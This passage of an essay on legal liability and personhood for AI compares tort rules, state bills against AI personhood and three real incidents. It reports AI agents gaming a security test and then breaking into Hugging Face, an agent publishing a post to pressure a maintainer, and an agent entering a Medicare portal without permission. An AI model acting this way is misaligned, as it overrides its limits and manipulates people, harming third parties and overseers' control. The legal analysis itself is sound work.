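Strict liability would not necessarily make the bank take more of the precautions in the table. The filter is still its cheapest option at \$25,000 a year, including the \$10,000 it would expect to pay victims. But the bank, rather than the victims, would bear the remaining risk. It would also have a reason to look for safeguards that no court would have thought to require, and to withdraw a product that does more harm than good.

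The four rules assign liability differently when nobody is at fault. The third column of the table shows such a case, in which the filter was on, the developer's tests had found nothing, and the cartridge had seemed to fit.

| Rule | Who pays Lena in the original accident | Who pays her if everyone was careful | Standard it follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Bank, developer and Ines | Nobody | Design control, if people should have known |
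| EU product liability | Bank and developer | Bank and developer, unless the state-of-knowledge defence applies | Design control |
| Liability for employees | Bank, for its manager | Nobody, unless courts extend the rule to programs | Control over the work |
| Abnormally dangerous activities | Nobody | Nobody | Control over the danger |

None of these rules depends on whether the program can feel.

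Legislators can decide in advance who is liable, as British road traffic law shows. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, as the think tank interface explains, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how a car drives in self-driving mode. The manufacturer or software developer is responsible instead. Under an earlier British act, the car's insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Such rules would make it much harder for Tesla to claim that its customer was always responsible.

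### When one of them cannot pay

Suppose a California jury hearing the negligence claim assigns 50% of the fault to the bank, 30% to the developer and 20% to Ines. Her share is \$200,000, but she has no insurance and can't pay it. A rule that isn't specific to AI determines who bears that loss.

Under **several liability**, each defendant pays only its own share, so Lena doesn't receive Ines's share. Under **joint and several liability**, Lena can collect the whole million from any one defendant, which must then recover what it can from the others. California has combined the two since 1986, making each defendant liable for all of a victim's economic losses but only for its own share of her pain and suffering.

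| Rule | Developer pays | Bank pays | Lena goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | \$300,000 | \$500,000 | \$200,000 |
| California's mixture | \$352,500 | \$587,500 | \$60,000 |
| Joint and several liability | \$375,000 | \$625,000 | \$0 |

In the last two rows, the developer and the bank split what Ines can't pay three to five, in proportion to their fault. In California they split only her 20% share of the \$700,000 in economic losses, which is \$140,000. The developer pays \$52,500 of that and the bank \$87,500. Ines's \$60,000 share of the damages for pain and suffering stays unpaid.

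Joint and several liability can be harsh. If the developer had also gone bankrupt, the bank would have to pay the whole million even though it was only half at fault. But unlike Lena, the bank could have checked the developer's finances and required it to carry insurance before launching the product, which is a good reason to make the bank bear the risk.

The EU Directive makes manufacturers jointly and severally liable. The bank could not reduce Lena's claim by blaming Ines, because another person's mistake doesn't lower what a manufacturer owes the victim. If the bank paid, it could normally recover part of the money from the developer. It would lose that right if the developer was a small company when it supplied the software and the bank had waived the right in their contract. The bank would then bear the full \$1 million. Lena could be compensated for pain and suffering only as far as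 national law allows.

If Lena had been partly at fault, say by leaning over the stove after Ines had told her to stand back, an English court could reduce her damages, but not to zero. The Taskforce's example of such fault is someone who follows a route planned by an AI system despite knowing that the route is dangerous and that a safer one exists.

Dividing fault becomes harder when several companies' agents work together. For example, the bank's agent might ask a supplier's agent for compatible cartridges, and that agent might ask a third, which gets it wrong. Srinivasan (2026) argues that section 1714.46 stops each company from blaming its machine but doesn't specify how a court should split the loss among them. She wants a record of every handover between agents, a way to trace each agent to its developer, and one of three rules: joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault,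 or a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. The presumption looks most useful for victims because it gives them one defendant to start with, the one best placed to obtain the records.

### What the law still leaves uncovered

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI that were trying to cheat on a security test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. A person who did this could face prosecution. But the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), and it is hard to show that any person intended a break-in that surprised the agents' makers. Weil told reporters that current law might leave nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it.

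California's section 1714.46 doesn't fix this, because removing a defence doesn't supply a missing element of the offence. Civil fraud has the same problem. In England a claimant has to show that a human knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, so if an AI purchasing agent lies to a supplier by its own choice, the supplier may have no fraud claim against anyone. Under Abbott and Sarch's functional definitions, the agent might have intention, but it can't be a defendant. A victim can still sue for negligence if she can show that someone set the agent up carelessly.

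European liability law is also weak on harm caused during testing. A manufacturer is not liable under the new Directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and a developer could argue that it had done neither with a model it was still testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses harm before commercial release as one of the issues behind the renewed calls for European liability rules.

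In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. It could have helped people claim for losses the product rules exclude, including lost money, where national law allows such claims. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October 2026 for its return or for a new liability act, while a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. The AI Act regulates how companies build and sell AI systems, but it doesn't give victims a general right to compensation.

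Companies that build general-purpose models are the hardest to hold liable. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the Taskforce's conclusion that they will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (December 2026) still found essential gaps, especially for model developers, and Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents* (2026) argues that current law falls short. The bank in Lena's case could bear the loss, because it may owe its customers and their guests a duty of care while its contract with the developer prevents it from passing the cost on.

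Two proposals in the US Congress would change developers' liability. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would apply a negligence rule to hacking, making a developer liable if it had not reasonably restricted its models' ability to hack. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would impose strict liability, holding developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Under her draft, the developer could owe Lena \$1 million even if its tests had found no problems.

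The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how hard developers look for problems. Under a negligence rule, a developer's test results are the best evidence against it, and a company that never ran the test could more easily claim ignorance. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though everyone else depends on them to do so. Courts can reduce this problem by holding a company liable for what it should have known, but the victim then has to prove that a test nobody ran would have revealed the danger. Strict liability removes the advantage of not knowing, since the developer pays either way. But developers would still have a reason to keep quiet about what they find, because disclosure makes it easier for victims to link a harm to the model. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or independent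 experts should check developers' investigations in advance.

All these rules assume that the victim can find someone to sue. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a scheme by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard that borrows from medieval English law on animals. A low-risk system with a clear owner is like a Pomeranian, and a riskier one whose owner can still control it is like a pit bull. Low-risk software that thousands of people copy and modify is like a fox, which people tolerate. A dangerous system that nobody controls, such as an agent that earns its own money and creates further agents, is like a wolf.

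If a wolf injures someone, there may be no one who has to pay under any of the four rules. The EU Directive lets member states use special funds, preferably not financed with public money, to compensate victims of defective products when no one is liable or the liable parties are insolvent. If a levy on AI developers financed such a fund, they would pay for harm that nobody could trace to any one of them.

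## Deciding whether to make the system a legal person

An AI agent with no owner could earn a lot of money and still pay its victims nothing, because it cannot legally own money or answer a claim. Legislators could change that by making it a legal person. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper on the law of England and Wales, describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations. A legal person can usually own property, make contracts, hold rights against others, owe them duties, and sue or be sued in its own name.

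The law can grant the rights and duties of a legal person separately. A company can own a café and sign contracts, but it can't vote or marry. India has given a form of legal personality to temples, and New Zealand has given one to a river. None of this required proof that these entities can feel, or agreement among philosophers on whether companies are moral agents. So a legislature could give legal personality to an AI system that acts but can't be wronged.

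Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, warn against confusing two kinds of legal person. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, and can abolish them. It recognises natural persons, such as human beings, but does not create them, and their basic rights rest on facts about what they are. Whether an AI system can suffer might matter a great deal to someone who wants the law to recognise it as a natural person, but it matters much less to someone who wants to make it a fictional person, like a company, that can pay for the harm it does.

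### Proposals since 2017

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots, under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots would in the long run become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics objected in an open letter the next year. They argued that a robot with the status of a human being would hold human rights, that one with the status of a company would need people to direct it, and that one with the status of a trust would still need a human trustee.

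The point about human rights holds only if a robot would have to receive every right a human has, and companies are legal persons without all of those rights. The point about companies is better, but it supports requiring a human owner or manager rather than refusing legal personhood altogether. The Commission never proposed electronic persons, and in 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

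The Law Commission returned to the idea in July 2025, calling it a "potentially radical option" for reform. It made no recommendation and doubted that current systems were advanced enough. It noted that an AI person could fill gaps in liability, that separating developers from liability might encourage innovation, and that a system which could itself be liable would have a reason to behave safely. It also noted that companies might use AI systems as "liability shields", and that arranging for a system to hold enough money to meet claims would be complicated. The separation that might encourage innovation is also what would shield companies, so whether it is a benefit depends on who pays for harm when the developer no longer has to.

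A court would also need a standard for judging an AI person's conduct. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports the Commission's question about professional negligence. Judges compare an accountant accused of negligence with a reasonable accountant, but an AI system may be much better than any accountant at some tasks and worse at others.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that societies assign for practical reasons, and sets aside the question of what AI systems really are. On this view, an AI system could make contracts and face sanctions without having a vote, and without anyone settling whether it is conscious. The paper is mainly concerned with agents that run for a long time and remember what they have done. In its main example, an agent pays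 for its own servers, outlives its owner and then causes harm.

Leibo and colleagues draw on a precedent in maritime law. A ship's owner may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay a claim. They suggest that a court could likewise seize an AI agent's funds or "arrest" its software.

Alexander and colleagues deny that such cases make ships into persons. In 1828 the United States sued 422 casks of wine, though nobody thought the casks had done anything wrong. Suing an object lets a court decide who may have it when the owner is absent or unknown. If Alexander and colleagues are right, legislators might let courts seize an ownerless agent's money in much the same way, without making the agent a person. That looks simpler, provided someone can find the money. Neither approach deals well with the software, because an agent, unlike a ship, may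 be running in more than one country at once.

Leibo and colleagues therefore want every AI person to be "addressable", with a stable identity that others can find and hold to its obligations. An official register or a cryptographic address could provide that identity. English companies already have to register, name their directors and the people who control them, and file annual accounts. But the people who register agents will mostly be those willing to answer for them. Someone who wants an agent to be untraceable won't register it unless banks and hosting companies refuse to serve unregistered agents.

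### Giving an AI system something to lose

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have a different reason for giving AI systems rights. In their 2024 paper "AI Rights for Human Safety", they consider future systems that are as capable as people but have goals that conflict with human goals. They argue that people and such systems would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do better by disabling the other, whatever the other did, although both would be better off at peace. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs. Each side could then profit from a long series of small trades, which a conflict would end.

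Suppose an agent could steal \$5 million from the businesses it works for, after which nobody would deal with it again. If the law doesn't let it own anything, honest work earns it nothing, so it has no income to lose by stealing. If it can keep \$1 million a year from honest work, honesty pays better as long as it expects to keep trading for more than five years. In the formula for deterrence, $pL > g$, owning property increases $L$, the amount the agent stands to lose.

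The law protects some animals, such as dogs, from needless harm because they can suffer. Salib and Goldstein think similar protection for AI systems would do little for human safety. They propose protecting an AI system's property because of what the system might otherwise do to people. This reason doesn't depend on the system's welfare, so the proposal would make sense even for an agent that nobody could wrong.

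The proposal works only if the agent plans ahead, wants things that money can buy, and can't get much more by force than by trade. An agent that expects to become far stronger might trade peacefully until it no longer needs to. Its savings could also pay for an attack. The agent must also control its money, because it has little reason to protect an account that its human owner can empty at any time.

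### When the AI entity can't pay

An AI that is a legal person could compensate its victims if it had enough money, but the people who decide how much it starts with have a reason to choose a small amount. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank treats AI personality as a grant of limited liability, so victims can take what the entity owns but not what its owner owns. In his abstract, he asks who bears the cost when such an entity causes harm (reprinted in Solum 2026, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*).

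Suppose an AI entity holds \$100,000 and causes \$10 million of harm. Its victim recovers 1% of her loss and bears the other \$9.9 million. The entity's owner also has too little reason to prevent the harm. Say a safeguard costs \$20,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of the harm from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents an expected $0.005 \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 50{,}000$ dollars of harm a year, which is more than it costs. But the entity can lose at most \$100,000, so the safeguard saves the owner only \$500 a year.

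Companies have limited liability too, and some hold very little. Zucca argues that AI entities would make the problem worse, partly because owners could create them at almost no cost. Imagine an owner with \$10 million who could run the whole business through one entity or divide it among many:

| Number of entities | Money in each | What the victim of a \$10 million harm receives | What the owner's other entities keep |
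|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$10 million | \$10 million | \$0 |
| 10 | \$1 million | \$1 million | \$9 million |
| 20 | \$500,000 | \$500,000 | \$9.5 million |
| 100 | \$100,000 | \$100,000 | \$9.9 million |

The owner has put \$10 million into the business in every row. A rule that each entity must hold at least \$100,000 wouldn't help, because even the last row complies with it. Raising the minimum to \$500,000 would still leave 95% of the owner's money protected. This fits Zucca's finding that entities keep most of the shield even when each takes on a few units of activity.

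The other difference is that many entities run on the same underlying model, so one defect can make all of them cause harm at once. That undermines insurance, which works well when accidents are independent. Suppose 1,000 entities each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing a \$10 million harm. An insurer expects ten claims a year and can cover them by charging each entity about \$100,000 plus a share of the insurer's costs. It will face more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 100.

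Now suppose the harm comes only from a defect in the shared model. The defect has a 1% chance of appearing in any year and affects all 1,000 entities when it does. The average cost is still \$100 million a year. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other it owes \$10 billion, or a hundred years' premiums. It may well go bankrupt and leave the victims unpaid.

Rules that require insurers to hold reserves may not fix this. One common standard requires enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. If the shared defect has a 0.4% chance of appearing each year, or one year in 250, an insurer could meet the standard without holding any capital for it. Work that cut the chance to 0.1% would prevent an expected \$30 million of harm a year but wouldn't change the required capital. Zucca concludes that such rules can provide almost no reward for preventing rare,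 shared failures.

### Capital, insurance and reaching the owner

The remedies work differently depending on whether one entity causes harm or all of them do. In the next table, an owner has 100 entities with \$100,000 each. In the last column, a shared defect makes every entity cause a separate \$10 million harm, for a total of \$1 billion.

| Remedy | One victim receives | Each of 100 victims receives |
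|---|---|---|
| None | \$100,000 | \$100,000 |
| Each entity must hold \$1 million | \$1 million | \$1 million |
| Victims can claim against all the owner's entities | \$10 million | \$100,000 |
| Each entity must carry \$10 million of insurance | \$10 million | \$10 million, if the insurer can pay \$1 billion |
| The developer must pay whatever the entities can't | \$10 million | \$10 million, if the developer can pay \$990 million |

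A high minimum protects victims only if it matches the harm an agent could do. Requiring \$10 million from every entity would make sense for agents that trade in dangerous chemicals, but it would shut out a café owner whose agent only books tables. For small owners, insurance is cheaper than putting up the minimum, and an insurer can refuse to cover a badly tested model. But insurers can price a defect only if they know about it, and often only the developer has the test results.

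Letting victims claim against all of an owner's entities removes the advantage of having separate ones. Zucca recommends this, but it helps little when all the entities fail together, so he would also make developers liable for defects in their models and require them to hold capital to pay for the harm. He compares the developer to a bank that makes loans, bundles them and sells them to investors. After such bundles failed, new rules required the bank to keep at least 5% of the risk. If a developer had to bear 5% of the \$9.9 million that one entity can't pay, it would owe \$495,000 and the victim would still lose more than \$9.4 million. Zucca thinks the developer should bear nearly all of the shortfall, and the full harm caused by defects in its models if nobody can observe how carefully it worked.

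All of this also applies to ordinary companies. Ines's bank could already transfer its purchasing agent to a subsidiary with \$100,000 in its account, even though the agent isn't a legal person. Refusing to make AI systems legal persons therefore doesn't stop people from using thinly funded entities to avoid liability, but it does stop them from getting a new and cheaper kind of entity to use this way.

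### American states that have refused

No American state is close to granting AI systems legal personality, but several have passed laws against it. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that Idaho and Utah bar government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person and that North Dakota has done the same. Legislators in other states have since proposed similar measures:

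| State | What the measure does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota, Utah | Deny AI legal personality | Laws since 2022, 2023 and 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from the legal meaning of "person" | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Bars personality for AI, animals, objects and parts of the environment | Passed the House 94 to 2, died in the Senate in May 2026 |
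| Missouri | Declares AI non-sentient | Passed a House committee 9 to 0, died when the session ended |
| Ohio | Declares AI nonsentient, bars personality and assigns liability | Three hearings in 2025 and no committee vote |
| Kentucky | Would confirm that AI is not a person or a shield from criminal liability | Representative Adrielle Camuel announced it in September 2026 |

Tennessee's law is the narrowest. *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (Tennessee General Assembly, 2025) rewrites one definition so that "person" includes a company and excludes AI. It passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), and the bill tracker FastDemocracy lists it as Public Chapter 781. Its sponsors, quoted in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), pointed to companies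 that had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives.

According to BillTrack50's *HB3546* (2026), Oklahoma's bill would not have changed the status of companies and towns. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that he wanted to stop companies from blaming AI for accidents. In HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), he says his bills "got caught up in the Senate" and that he may bring some of the ideas back.

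LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) records that a committee unanimously supported Missouri's bill. The state-law site ungovr says Missouri's broader AI bills failed partly because the Trump administration wanted states to leave AI to the federal government, and partly because of fears of losing nearly \$900 million for rural broadband. Trau's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026) reported on 9 November that Ohio legislators would probably miss their December deadline.

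Liability explains only part of the opposition to legal personhood for AI. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights. A state legislator then introduced a bill against granting legal status to nonhuman things, including AI, atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and the weather. Bills in South Carolina and Missouri used the same 11 categories, which came from Utah's law.

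The law professor Michael Froomkin told SAN that making a program a legal person would be silly, because its makers might argue that they weren't responsible for what it did. But he doesn't think this is the most urgent problem, and would rather have states decide whether a chatbot is a product or a service, since the liability rules differ and victims' lawyers now have to argue over which apply. His priorities seem right, because courts have so far shown little sympathy for companies that describe their chatbots as separate entities.

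### Whether liability needs a ruling on sentience

Ohio's bill is the most detailed of the group. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" and denies them any form of legal personality. An AI system couldn't marry, own property or serve as a company's director or manager. The bill also contains several rules about responsibility:

- **Harm:** the owner or user who directed or employed the system is responsible for any harm it causes, directly or indirectly.
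- **Defects:** a developer or manufacturer may be liable if a defect in the system caused the harm.
- **Liability of the AI:** any attempt to hold the system itself liable is void.
- **Labels:** calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" doesn't by itself reduce anyone's liability.
- **Shell companies:** a victim can reach a parent company if it deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to avoid paying, used its corporate structure to deflect liability, or controlled the AI while trying to shield itself.

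Under the rule about labels, certifying a program as a responsible moral agent would not excuse the people who deploy it. The bank could still present its test results, but it would have to show that its safeguards matched the harm the program could do. The rule about shell companies addresses Zucca's problem, but less fully than his proposal would. A victim of the owner with 100 entities would have to prove that the owner underfunded them on purpose or met another of the bill's conditions. Under Zucca's proposal, showing that one person controlled them all would be enough.

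The rule about harm is less clear. If Lena sued over her burns in Ohio, the bank would be an owner because it deployed the program, and Ines would be a user because she directed it. The rule doesn't mention carelessness, so either might owe Lena \$1 million even if both had been careful. Ines had much less control than the bank, but the bill doesn't specify how to divide the loss between them. It also counts anyone who "creates" a system as an owner, which seems to include the developer, although the rule about defects treats developers more leniently. Strohacker (2025) notes in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, the legislature's official summary, that the bill defines "emergent properties", meaning behaviour that nobody programmed or expected, but never uses the term.

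None of these rules depends on the declaration that AI is nonsentient. Whether something can feel doesn't determine whether it or its owner is liable. The law holds owners liable when their dogs bite, even though dogs can feel, and it holds companies liable for the harm they cause, even though companies can't. Strohacker derives the liability of owners and users from the ban on holding the AI liable, without mentioning sentience. California reached a similar goal by forbidding defendants to blame a system's autonomy, and its law doesn't mention sentience either.

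Even the ban on holding an AI liable doesn't by itself make anyone else liable. Nobody can sue a hammer, and sometimes nobody is liable for an injury that involved one. Ohio's drafters needed a separate rule to hold owners and users responsible, and that rule would work just as well without the declaration.

*What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) reports that the bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, has a reason for the declaration that has little to do with compensation. He believes that human beings are made in the image of God and that no machine is, however well made. "It makes no difference the ability of a donkey to speak," he said. He also wants courts to hold the human responsible and not "some machine that somebody hid behind". Someone can share that second aim without accepting his theology, and the liability rules would serve it without the declaration.

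Cory Scott of Cleveland State University, who testified on the bill, suggested replacing "sentience" with "consciousness", by which he meant autonomy, reflective thought and self-awareness. He reasoned that animals are sentient, but nobody treats them as rational decision makers. That is a good reason to think sentience is the wrong test, but his definition of consciousness is closer to the capability standard than to having experiences. Adopting his definition would give the bill a different problem, because AI systems might come to meet it.

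Among the other witnesses, TechNet, an industry group, called the bill's liability rules an existential risk for developers. Scott pointed out that the bill's definition of AI would cover spellcheckers and satellite navigation, and asked for an exemption for people who release their software openly. Claggett said he would tighten the definition. The Alliance for Secure AI supported the bill because it would stop a company from deploying a harmful system and then blaming its "AI agent".

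The declaration would settle a question about moral patients, but it would not get Lena any money. If only sentient beings can be wronged, declaring AI nonsentient for all legal purposes implies that the law need never protect it for its own sake. The declaration would probably also prevent a court from treating an AI system as a natural person on the ground that it can suffer, although the ban on legal personality already does that.

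### Whether such laws should expire

Tony Rost, who runs the organisation The Harder Problem, objects in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* that none of these state laws and bills has an expiry date or requires anyone to review the science. He accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness. But he cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade was 25 to 30%. He suggests that the laws lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major finding by a body such as the National Academies trigger a review.

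He also fears that officials will treat the question as closed. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using funds to promote gun control. It didn't ban research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96%. Rost concedes that the AI laws don't restrict research money, so the comparison is loose. His criticism also fits Ohio's and Missouri's bills better than Tennessee's law. The bills declare a fact that could turn out to be false, while Tennessee's law only defines a word and makes no claim about what AI systems experience.

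Legislators can repeal any of these laws, so Rost is wrong that they close the question permanently. An expiry date would make legislators reopen it, but it would be risky for the liability rules. If Ohio's whole bill lapsed after ten years because nobody renewed it, companies could again try to blame their machines, which would by then be doing far more. A legislature could avoid this by making the liability rules permanent, scheduling a review of the ban on legal personality, and leaving out the declaration about sentience. Britain did something similar for animals by setting up a standing committee that advises Parliament as the evidence on their sentience changes.

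## Testing capability, sentience and control on real cases

Ines and Lena are fictional, so we know exactly who knew what. Investigators of real harms have to find that out, and sometimes can't. In three real cases, a test car killed a pedestrian, an AI agent published an attack on a programmer, and another agent got into a government health website. This section applies the questions asked about the emptied account to each case, from whether the system acted to whether the law should make it a person.

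### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the driving seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the crash, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path each time the label changed. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. To avoid false alarms, they had made the software wait a second before braking hard, and they had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while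 their system was driving.

The car was travelling at about 19 metres a second, so it was still more than 100 metres away when it detected her. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, which is realistic on a dry road, it would have stopped in

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 26 \text{ metres}$$

A driver who took a second and a half to react would have needed about 55 metres to stop, so Vasquez could probably have stopped too, if she could have seen Herzberg from that distance in the dark. But she was looking down while her phone streamed a television talent show. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to the show and was looking at work messages.

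The Board named her inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures and supervision, and Arizona's oversight of the tests. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. It had cameras inside the cars but rarely checked the recordings. Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager, had warned executives by email that the programme was unsafe.

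Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

Uber's self-driving car acted in the basic sense that it steered and set its speed without anyone directing it at the time. But it did not respond to moral reasons, and its software never identified the person in the road as a person. It therefore wasn't a moral agent under either the capability or the sentience standard, and there were no grounds for blaming it or making it a legal person. There was also no responsibility gap, since Uber's managers could easily have foreseen that someone monitoring a car alone for hours might stop paying attention.

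Under the design control standard, responsibility falls mainly on those managers, because they chose the size of the crew and approved a system that relied on one person to brake. Vasquez also had some control and deserved some blame. Unlike the typical person in a moral crumple zone, she had the time and authority to stop the car. But she was the only person prosecuted.

### The agent that attacked a programmer

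Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a small change that would make the code run faster. PC Gamer reported in *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* that Shambaugh turned it down because the task was open only to human contributors. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about him, and according to Willison (2026), it accused him of prejudice in the post. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh described the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

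The agent's owner came forward anonymously a few days later. In The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the owner calls the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. The owner gave it an isolated virtual machine and its own accounts, and switched it between models from several companies. The owner later shared the agent's personality file, which included instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it was right. The owner denies ordering the post or reading it before it appeared, and has apologised to Shambaugh.

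According to Shambaugh's own account, copied on Longterm Wiki, the isolated machine kept the owner's personal data from leaking, and switching models meant that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The owner did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

If the owner's story is true, no person chose to attack Shambaugh, so the agent's behavior was more clearly an action than the car's was. The agent also used moral language, which the car could not. An investigator would want to test whether it would still have accused Shambaugh of prejudice if he had rejected the code for containing a bug. If so, the accusation was only a means of getting the code accepted. The investigator would have to repeat the test on every model the owner had used, since one might respond to moral reasons and another might not.

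The agent also published an apology and kept offering code to other projects. Nothing suggests that it could feel remorse, so someone who thinks the purpose of blame is to make the wrongdoer feel remorse would see no point in blaming it.

The owner is still to blame for giving an unsupervised agent the means to publish and telling it to be stubborn. Even without foreseeing this particular post, the owner could have foreseen that such an agent might insult a stranger. If the owner knew about the post during those six days, leaving the agent running was worse than setting it up, because by then the owner knew what it had done and to whom.

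Shambaugh doesn't know who owns the agent, so to recover money he would first have to persuade a court to make a website or a model company identify the owner. Then he would have to prove defamation, which in the United States generally requires at least carelessness about the truth, and much of the post might count as opinion. In California, the owner could not use the agent's autonomy as a defense. Making the agent a legal person would be worse for Shambaugh, because the defendant would probably have no money and the owner could avoid liability more easily.

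### The agent that got into a Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered an Australian government website for Medicare statistics without permission and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI acknowledged that the agent ran on an internal model without the safeguards the company applies to its public products (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

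The company didn't notice for almost two months. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it began to review billions of earlier runs. Nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament in November, show what followed. This timeline combines the account of them in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) with details from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026):

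| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | Staff read the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
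| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public, and the government orders a review |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appears before a parliamentary inquiry |
| 10 November | The government accepts the review's 18 recommendations |

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a full account, but that it should have shared its early findings sooner. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) calls the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". Pearlman reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) that Kwon told the inquiry the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat.

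The review's remit in PM&C's *Terms of Reference* included whether Australia's offences and penalties were adequate. A prosecution would face an obstacle similar to the one in American hacking law. The prosecutor would have to prove that a person or company had intention or knowledge, because in law an AI agent has neither, as the lawyer Blaine Hattie explained in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026).

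In November, it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese didn't directly answer when reporters asked whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law.

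The government plans legislation in 2027 and a new regulator that can impose significant penalties. The recommendations it accepted include considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop an AI model they developed from doing harm. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

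This agent also acted, since it pursued its task in a way nobody had asked for. It could probably have explained why people shouldn't enter computer systems without permission, but it did so anyway, so it did badly on the test that matters for the capability standard. Control is much simpler than in Shambaugh's case, because OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user.

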